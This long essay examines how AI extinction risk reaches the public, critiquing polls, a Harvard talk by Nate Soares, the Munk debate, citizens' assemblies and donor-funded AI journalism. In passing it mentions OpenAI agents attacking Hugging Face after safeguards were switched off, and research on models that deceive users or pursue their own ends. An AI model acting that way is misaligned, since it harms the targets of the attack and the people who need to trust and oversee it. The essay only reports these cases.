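Field thinks that experts hold one of two settled worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't, and that neither group changes its mind easily. He may be right, but his experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small and answers this varied, the average ratings after two passages would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's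 answers before and after reading is a more sensitive test, but it could still have missed an effect the size of the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found.

Field also suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. His evidence is that experts worried more if they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument that machines with very different goals would take the same steps. But the correlation between knowing the term and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in the subject. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's explanation should have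 helped at least a little, though a passage that takes under five minutes to read can't teach much.

Even this paper's abstract omits a qualification. It says that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another table shows that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it.

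The survey also shows how much the result depends on the statement respondents are given. Of the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Because the figures add up to 120 per cent, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves attention. But a reporter could use the same survey to write either that most experts worry about catastrophe or that four in ten think the fears are overblown.

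Experiments like these are rare. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, 12.4 per cent used survey experiments and 3.2 per cent analysed the news. The reviewers were surprised that almost none of the research addressed artificial general intelligence. Most evidence on public views of extinction therefore comes from opinion polls.

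### What the polls asked

Several pollsters surveyed Americans during or just after the wave of extinction stories. The figures below come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
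| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
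| AP-NORC | Published in October | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Journalists could use this table to report very different figures for how many Americans fear extinction. Talking Points Memo adds up Politico's three groups and reports that 63 per cent see at least a moderate risk. Leaving out the "moderate" group would give 37 per cent, and counting only people who think extinction is almost certain would give 17 per cent. All three figures are correct, but they don't show what people mean by "moderate", which could be a 2 per cent chance to one person and a 30 per cent chance to another.

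The word "potentially" in Quinnipiac's question makes 73 per cent easier to reach, because someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" about it. A report that gives only the 73 per cent leaves out that, when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves.

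Comparisons with older polls can mislead in the same way. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that 54 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in May 2023 that AI would threaten humanity. On the same question, 31 per cent said that AI would help humanity. The 73 per cent figure from 2026 does not show that fear has risen since then, because the 2026 question asked how concerned people were. A person who expects AI to help on balance could have answered "help" in 2023 and "somewhat concerned" in 2026 without changing their mind.

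The choice of options matters even more for questions about policy. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent called a slowdown a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of the Politico respondents who wanted a pause would probably have settled for a slowdown if the poll had offered that option.

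The Blaze, a conservative outlet, and Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning one, have also both used Politico's poll to stress how closely the parties agree. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17 per cent think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. But 72 per cent on the left see at least a moderate risk, compared with 61 per cent on the right. That 11-point gap is modest by the standards of American politics, but not negligible.

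### A rise of three points

Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question in August and September, so its polls are more useful for measuring change. The share of people who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. The extinction stories appeared between the two polls, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the rise.

However, each poll questioned only a sample of Americans, and another sample taken on the same day would have given a slightly different answer. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from sampling alone) is

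√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margin of error, which is 3.8 points. The rise of three points falls inside it. The true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven.

The three-point margin of error printed under the poll applies to a single figure. A change between two figures has a larger margin because each figure has its own error, but readers often compare the change with the printed margin.

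Opinion may well have moved, but these two polls can't establish it. Even if nobody had changed their mind, a three-point gap in either direction would appear by chance about 12 times in 100. Detecting a change of that size would take about 2,000 people in each poll. "The highest since March" adds little, because one reading in any series has to be the highest.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life goes back further. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September the figure was 53 per cent. So most of the rise came well before Coxon's post, and the poll showed no further rise after the month of extinction stories. This is the best evidence that September's coverage changed less than its volume suggests. But the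 question is about daily life, and someone who has just begun to fear for humanity in the 2030s might still find AI useful at work.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about extinction itself over a longer period. Between 2023 and the latest poll, the share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among liberals, since the margin of error for the difference would be about eight points even if each poll had included only 300 of them.

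The amount of coverage does not easily explain this, because it grew for everybody. Nor do differences between the outlets that liberals and conservatives read. The earlier comparison of American outlets, though weak, found that right-leaning ones stressed extinction more, which should have moved conservatives at least as much. Party politics is a more likely explanation. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and people who distrust him may have come to distrust the technology he promotes. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said that AI is developing too fast. Some of the change may also reflect a shift since 2023 in who calls themselves liberal.

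### The coverage or the events?

Even a large and certain jump in September would not have shown that journalists caused it. The attack on Hugging Face and the companies' calls for a slowdown were alarming in themselves, and a poll at the end of the month measures the combined effect of the events and the news coverage.

Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't help much either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. If they turned out to be more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried.

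People also learn about AI from their own lives. In 2023, Quinnipiac's analyst named the youngest Americans as the one group that didn't see AI as a likely "vehicle of destruction". In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, however, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's speed than people over 60. The questions differ, so the reversal may be smaller than it looks. If it is real, the job market may explain it better than news coverage does, because young people are seeking the entry-level jobs that companies hope to automate.

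A panel study would help, because pollsters would question the same people before and after a wave of coverage and could see whose views had changed. Researchers have already questioned an audience at Harvard in this way. But a panel still can't separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage. Hardly anyone learned of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, except through the news.

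Newsrooms can control how they report an event, and an experiment can measure the effect on readers. If researchers gave some readers a "went rogue" report of the attack and others a report that mentioned the switched-off safeguards, any clear difference in whom the two groups blamed would come from the wording. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments compare different topics, so they can't show how readers respond when two newspapers cover the same event differently.

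### What worried people know

None of these poll figures shows how much people understand. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP's reporters that his main worry is losing his job. He can picture self-driving trucks on the I-35 motorway day and night, loading and unloading. When he turned to machines killing people, he mentioned *The Terminator* and said, "People relate to that." A pollster would record both fears as concern, although he described a mechanism only for the first, which he could check by watching whether haulage companies buy such trucks.

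Talking Points Memo adds that nobody should treat majority opinion on this subject as a good guide to reality. That includes reassuring majorities, since the risk would have been the same if 63 per cent of Americans had told Politico it was negligible.

Pollsters could learn more by adding factual questions, such as whether Evan Hubinger was talking about today's models when he gave his figure of more than 10 per cent, and whether anybody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The answer to both is no. Someone who gets the first wrong may be too frightened of the chatbot on their phone, while someone who gets the second wrong may be too relaxed about what happened in July, yet both could tell Quinnipiac they are "somewhat concerned".

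## What do university events and public debates add?

At a public talk, people can ask a speaker who says AI might kill everyone what would change their mind, which they can't do when reading an article, and the rest of the audience hears the answer. A debate also makes opponents reply to each other on the spot, whereas a reporter usually interviews them separately and quotes a sentence from each. An hour is long enough for a speaker to go through an argument and for somebody to question its weakest step.

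But an event reaches far fewer people than a news report. A good performer can also win over an audience with a poor argument, as Steven Pinker said when he declined to debate Scott Alexander. Until recently, hardly anyone had measured what audiences take away from events about AI and extinction.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at the Harvard Science Center. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed his case for another 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views at the start and at the end.

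*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives an example of how a question can inform listeners. Soares had said that nobody knows what goes on inside an AI system. When challenged about explainable AI, a field that tries to find out, he answered that its progress is too slow to keep up with new models. Listeners who had never heard of the field learned that it exists and that the pace of its progress is part of the dispute.

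The survey's main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that outsiders do little to restrain the companies. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 per cent to above 95 per cent. They also rated their confidence and said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A fourth question was about their occupation. The second survey repeated all four questions and added one about how much people had heard about the subject before that day.

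About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second and 89 answered both. Among the 89, the median estimate moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards 96 per cent called the risk a global priority. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
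|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it.

The two headline figures make the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate both times. The median is the 45th answer when all 89 are ranked, so it can jump from "50" to "70" if a single person crosses the 60 per cent line. The mean is a better guide, and it rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The share who agreed rose from 93 per cent before the talk to 96 per cent after it, a difference of only two people. The event had a clearer effect on how strongly people agreed, since the share who chose "strongly agree" rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

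The 70 per cent also depends on the assumption in the question. Someone who expects governments to step in could give that answer and still put the actual chance of disaster at 10 per cent.

### Did people update their beliefs?

Kestin and Soares think these were real changes of belief. They point out that 29 of the 35 people who changed their estimate raised it, that those who raised it also tended to become more confident, and that newcomers changed their estimates most.

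They support the first point with a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This compares two explanations of the 35 changes. In one, a change is equally likely to go up or down. In the other, the chance of going up is 29 in 35, the share that actually did. The ratio for people who had heard only a little is easier to check. Nine of them changed their estimate and all nine raised it. If each change were a coin toss, the chance of that would be

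(1/2)^9 = 1/512

so the ratio is 512 to 1. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation has nothing to do with why people moved. Nine people convinced by a sound argument would produce the same 512 to 1 as nine people who liked the speaker, or nine who gave the answer they thought he wanted. The organisers had told the audience that they would compare the answers from before and after. The survey was anonymous, which would have eased the pressure without removing it.

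The evidence from confidence is weaker. The correlation between the two changes was 0.29, so one accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. A sales pitch also makes people more confident. After an hour spent mostly listening to one side, confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale among people who had heard only a little before, compared with an average of 0.3. Specialists disagree about this subject, so a newcomer who had understood the dispute might reasonably have left less sure.

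The difference between newcomers and experts is the best evidence for Kestin and Soares's reading. People who have heard an argument many times have little left to learn from it, so they should change their views least, as the experts did. But newcomers also have no settled opinion to defend, which would make them easier to sway with a bad argument. Participants were asked about their prior knowledge only in the second survey, so someone who had just learned a lot may have decided that they used to know only "a little". The apparent reversal among experts comes from two of the ten self-rated experts.

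### What the study couldn't control

The two surveys had no comparison group of people who heard a different talk or none at all. An event Harvard held in the same hall eleven months earlier would have been an obvious comparison. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2025) announces an evening with the science journalist Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* treats the fear of a rogue AI exterminating humanity as one of Silicon Valley's unfounded obsessions. If that audience's estimates had fallen by six points, the most likely conclusion would be that people move towards the view of whichever speaker they hear.

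The audience had also chosen to come to a talk with "Would Kill Us All" in its subtitle. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The researchers had answered a nearly identical question, but without the assumption about unrestrained companies. On arrival, 93 per cent of the audience agreed with a statement that only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with in 2024. Few of the 89 people in the audience were students. Four were undergraduates, 13 were retired and about half worked outside academia.

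Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. But to cancel out the average rise among the 89 who answered both surveys, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average (89 × 6.4 ÷ 40). That seems unlikely, since only six of the 89 lowered theirs at all.

Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided, but Kestin raised objections only as a moderator, and nobody was there to dispute Soares's replies. Kestin had collected the objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether models trained on human writing might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The paper itself describes the event as having "a single speaker presenting one perspective". Harvard University's announcement, *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), adopted that perspective too, telling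 readers that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction".

The speaker and the moderator then wrote the study. Soares campaigns against superintelligence, so he had a strong interest in showing that talks like his are effective. The paper discloses their roles and lists many of its own weaknesses, but someone who had no part in the event should run the next survey and repeat it a few months later. The Harvard audience answered as soon as the event ended, so we don't know whether the newcomers still held their new opinions in April.

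### Four scientists and a broken vote

On 22 June 2023, four prominent scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell, who argued against it, won, although about 64 per cent of voters still agreed with the motion. Global Nerdy's blog post *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* puts the swing at 4 points, and it was 6 points in an early count.

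The figures vary partly because the voting system failed at the end of the night and the organisers had to collect votes by email. A swing of 3 points could then appear even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people who opposed the motion answered the email, and 35 per cent of those who supported it. The share in favour would be

(0.67 × 0.35) / (0.67 × 0.35 + 0.33 × 0.40) ≈ 0.64

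which matches the published result.

Munk Debates (2023) also said that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. A 3-point swing doesn't show how many people changed their opinions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10 per cent of the audience had moved towards the motion and 13 per cent away from it, the swing would still be 3 points, but 23 per cent would have changed sides. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem by matching each person's two answers.

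Listeners could learn more from the debate than from its vote. It included about 40 minutes of open discussion, in which LeCun and Mitchell turned out to disagree with each other. LeCun accepted that people could one day build superintelligence and trusted engineers not to build an unsafe one, while Mitchell doubted that it was possible in the foreseeable future. Readers of a short article that quoted either of them as "a sceptic" would have missed this difference. LeCun also predicted that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, would soon be obsolete, but more than three years later the leading AI systems still rely on them.

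Even attentive listeners can get the details wrong. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a correction from Bengio. A long and careful summary of the debate had listed "10 to 50%" as his probability of an existential catastrophe, but he had been talking about the chance of superhuman AI, and the figure came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Another participant in the discussion thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but still moved towards Bengio's view, because Bengio had taught him something and the sceptics had made only points he already knew. If he had voted for the sceptics on the night, his vote would have looked like a failure for Bengio, even though he had moved towards Bengio's view.

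### Who gets invited?

Organisers need to fill seats, so they tend to invite people the public has heard of. Mitchell had already opposed a very similar motion in a 2021 Munk podcast debate with Stuart Russell, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Soares spoke at Harvard Law School the day after his evening at the Science Center, and the school's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) introduced his book as a bestseller already cited in Congress and the House of Lords. The Tech made him sound even more established by placing his institute at the University of California, Berkeley, when it is in the city of Berkeley but isn't part of the university.

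The Toronto debate had two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but nobody who studies how governments or armies behave, though the motion also depended on that. A 2018 debate at the University of Bath had a wider panel, including the sociologist Steve Fuller and the robot ethicist Kathleen Richardson. Its voting method was also better because it made it harder for people to copy other people's votes. The computer scientist Bryson (2018) describes in *Outcome of grand debate on AI ethics* how audience members voted anonymously with clickers before and after the debate, and couldn't see how others had voted until voting closed.

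Lecture series give one speaker even more time. In 2021 the BBC broadcast Russell's Reith Lectures, four radio talks given in different British cities, each followed by audience questions. He could cover autonomous weapons and the future of work as well as the control of superintelligent machines, so listeners who came for one subject also heard about the others. But he was already one of the best-known people in the field.

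Geoffrey Hinton has used his fame to give a public platform to respected researchers whom few newspaper readers could name. The Hinton Lectures began in Toronto in 2024 with Jacob Steinhardt. The 2025 speaker was Owain Evans, who studies how models learn to deceive people or behave in ways their makers didn't intend. Evans spoke on three evenings in a theatre, and WhatsYourTech's *Hinton Lectures warn of current and future risks from artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that anyone in the world could watch online.

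These events feature a wider range of people than of opinions. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* says that a committee of five AI safety experts, including Hinton, chose Evans, and that the foundation exists to increase awareness of AI's catastrophic risks. Global Risk Institute (2024) lists the first committee, which included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. A committee like this is well placed to find a speaker who knows the research but is unlikely to pick one who thinks the whole field is misguided.

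Hinton has also appeared on stage with someone who disagrees with him. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* describes a lecture in which he argued that chatbots understand language and that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The lecture ended in a "lively exchange" with Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. Frosst knows the technology well enough to challenge Hinton on details that a journalist or a physicist might not question.

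### Academics who write for themselves

Academics can also reach the public without an invitation by writing for The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by researchers. They write about their own subject with help from a professional editor, approve the final text and disclose their funding and affiliations. Other outlets can reprint the articles for free. The site is useful to the many experts whom reporters never call, since they need only an idea that an editor accepts.

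Such writing can also keep the content of an event available after it ends. Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell discussed AI hype at a public lecture in Princeton and then published the conversation. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan discusses Mitchell's story about asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. It produced one with an elephant and assured her that there was none. He explains that the chatbot was separate from the program that made the image and had no access to the result. Someone who hears only the story will probably conclude that the machine is stupid, but the explanation shows that its designers could fix this particular fault by connecting the two programs.

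Narayanan and Mitchell are both critics of hype, so their readers saw little argument against that criticism. When academics publish their own work, there is also no reporter who might call a rival for another view. The Conversation's editors can make an article clearer and ask for evidence, but the article is still one expert's account.

### When organisers choose the audience

People who attend a talk or open an article have chosen to do so. Citizens' assemblies reduce this self-selection by inviting people at random. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly whose organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 by a draw weighted to make the group resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

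The draw corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. University graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 38 per cent of the final group. The draw could not correct any bias that arose because nine in ten people never replied.

The 40 members met over two weekends in November 2025. They questioned experts and politicians, argued in small groups and voted on the wording of 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In the questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but none of the proposals deals directly with that danger. The members addressed it only in their general message, which calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions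 by themselves.

Whoever supplies the experts can influence an assembly's proposals. The main expert here was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly. One proposal asks for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members rated the organisers as highly neutral and may well have reached this proposal without prompting, but a second expert from an institution with nothing to gain would have made that easier to believe.

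Other assemblies have taken on narrower questions. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury of 24 people who spent four months on AI in Irish healthcare and made 25 recommendations. Randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, wrote guidelines for the local government's use of AI and presented them in July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026). Ordinary people have been patients and dealt with officials, so they bring relevant experience to such questions. It is less clear what they would make of superintelligence, and an assembly would be a good way to find out.

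Deliberative polls add the comparison group that the Harvard study lacked. The organisers survey a random sample, let its members discuss the subject and question competing experts, survey them again, and compare them with similar people who took no part. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes two deliberative polls on AI. In one, people considered whether governments should use AI in decisions about refugees, welfare and parole. In the other, which Stanford ran with Meta, 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. Participants in both polls became more favourable to AI, as the members of the Swiss assembly did.

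People who learned about AI at Harvard became more worried, while those who learned about it at these events became less worried. Both reactions could be reasonable, since a person can welcome software that helps to settle refugees and also fear a superintelligence. But the contrast is a problem for anyone who assumes that the public will come round to their view once it knows more, because what people hear about, and from whom, matters a great deal.

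### Persuaded or informed?

The Harvard survey measured opinions and confidence, and the Munk vote measured only opinions. Neither tested knowledge, so neither can show whether anyone learned anything. The 61 per cent at Harvard who didn't change their opinion could include people who had learned why Soares and LeCun disagree, and a change counted as a success could be a response to Soares's humour.

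A better study would randomly assign the people who booked seats to two halls. One audience would hear Soares and the other a critic such as Mitchell, for the same length of time and with the same moderator. Both audiences would answer the Harvard questions before and after, along with factual questions such as whether Soares says when superintelligence will arrive (he told the Harvard audience that he doesn't know) and whether he wants to ban self-driving cars (he doesn't). People would also write down the best argument against their own view, and supporters of that argument would judge whether it was stated fairly, without knowing who wrote it.

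If estimates rose in one hall and fell in the other while factual scores stayed the same, the speakers would have persuaded people without informing them. People would have learned something if the scores and written arguments improved in both halls, even if nobody changed their estimate. The researchers should ask everybody again three months later, because a newcomer may remember "70 per cent" long after forgetting the reasons for it.

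## Who pays for reporting on AI safety, and does it stay independent?

A charity whose donors have strong views on AI pays for the time of a growing number of reporters who cover the subject. Newspaper readers seldom know who paid for a reporter's time, whereas an audience can usually tell what a speaker wants, as when Nate Soares discussed his own book at Harvard.

### Why careful reporting costs so much

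A reporter can turn a company's announcement into a story in an hour. Checking the announcement can take days, because the reporter has to read the technical document, find a specialist the company didn't choose and understand the specialist's answer. An investigation of the company itself takes longer and may not produce a story. *Deepen Your Investment With a Major Gift*, a donor appeal from the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes the American magazine *Mother Jones*, lists fact-checking, legal review, travel and security among the costs. Legal review matters a good deal in reporting on AI companies, because they can afford to sue.

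Newsrooms have less money for reporting on AI safety than they used to. *National Geographic* laid off its last staff writers in 2023. In July 2025 the US Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, including support for the radio network NPR and local stations. NBC News announced large layoffs that October.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that funds reporting on AI, estimates in a fundraising text that there are only a few dozen full-time AI reporters, and says that in-depth investigations are suffering. Tarbell has reason to stress the shortage, because it is raising money to fix it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews charities for donors, wrote in 2025 that he never had trouble finding technology reporting to read and wasn't sure the field needed more fellowships. Both could be right, since there can be plenty of stories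 about AI but very few in-depth investigations.

### A fellowship with one dominant funder

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism started in 2022. Its main programme trains reporters and then pays them to work in other organisations' newsrooms. The center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* offered ten weeks of training, a week-long meeting near San Francisco and a nine-month placement. Fellows would get $60,000 to $80,000, and senior fellows $90,000 to $110,000. For the following year, the center's *Fellowship* offers three months of training and salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Host newsrooms have included CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*.

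The centre also pays for individual stories. CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*, a notice for science writers, advertises grants of $1,000 to $20,000 in six areas: the conduct of frontier companies, AI policy, explanatory articles, governments and armies, jobs, and China.

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center began to fund whole newsrooms. Semafor, which broke the news, described the centre as "close to the AI safety movement" (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). NPR's Power and Influence team gets $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, gets $480,000, according to Roush (2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Most later grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

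Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million given to the centre by 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied 89 per cent. The foundation gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about existential risk, supplied another 8 per cent.

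Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* quotes Coefficient Giving's description of its first grant, $999,000 to the organisation that then ran the fellowship. The foundation filed the grant under growing the community of people who work to reduce "global catastrophic risk". The centre's 2026 advertisement, posted on a forum for effective altruists, says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". The people behind the grant and the advertisement hope that better journalism will help their cause. They may be right, and readers have a legitimate interest in knowing about that aim.

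### The rules between donors and reporters

Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, describes two firewalls, one to keep donors out of the centre's work and another to keep the centre out of the newsrooms' work. Fellows answer to their newsroom's editors. The centre names every donor who gives more than $10,000. In *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist, the centre promises to choose people for merit and understanding, "not ideological alignment".

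These rules are ordinary for non-profit news. AJI, which publishes the American political news site NOTUS, follows a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News. The standard allows donations for coverage of a particular topic as long as the newsroom keeps full control and gives donors no right to review articles. Other newsrooms that follow it also have donors with an interest in what they cover. Proof News, for example, thanks DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, and a "Responsible Technology Initiative".

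The centre also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that put METR's doubts about GPT-5.6 in a headline. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* lists Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's main funder and commits it to disclosing the relationship whenever it reports on a funder. It also sets out the newsletter's view that AI might soon reshape society and could pose very large risks. The rules on conflicts of interest cover romantic and financial ties but exempt friendships, which is a large exemption in a small field where reporters, researchers and donors go to the same parties.

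In September 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This showed that the centre will sometimes refuse money, but it could afford to give up that amount. Giving up Coefficient Giving's money would close most of its programmes, so a better test of the firewall would be a long and damaging investigation of Coefficient Giving by a Tarbell fellow.

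### OpenAI's complaint

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, had sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit organisations critical of the company. Subpoenas are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. The organisations called them intimidation.

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about a story by a Tarbell fellow. OpenAI objected more to who had paid for the story than to the reporting. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations in the story, is also a donor to the Tarbell centre. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection.

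Crosson replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporter's funding and not the findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with the centre told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy instead of looking at itself. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns *The Verge*, stressed that the newsrooms' own editors directed the fellows. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. OpenAI declined to comment.

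OpenAI was right about the missing disclosure. The institute's recorded gift of $150,000 is less than 1 per cent of the centre's income, but readers can't judge whether a link matters unless they know about it. The omission didn't make the story wrong, though, and any reporter could have checked it by asking the seven organisations to show their subpoenas.

Tani thinks the fellows have produced scoops, including some critical of Anthropic, but he advises editors to think carefully before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. He also admits that Semafor had a fellow for several weeks in 2025 and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on the ethics of non-profit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

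### Do the donors choose the stories?

The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, makes the objection at greatest length in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Crozier (2026) repeated the objection in the same paper in September 2026, while extinction stories were leading the news, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

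The examples in the 2025 review don't fit the accusation very well. They include chatbots that may encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted output from models and the energy that data centres use. Only one, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the fear of losing control. Most of the others are present harms, which critics say get less attention because of talk about extinction. The review doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, many of whom write about the same things.

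NBC announced layoffs a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. A newsroom that can't afford all its own reporters will keep the one who costs it nothing, so the donor's subject still gets covered when others are dropped, even if nobody interferes with what reporters write.

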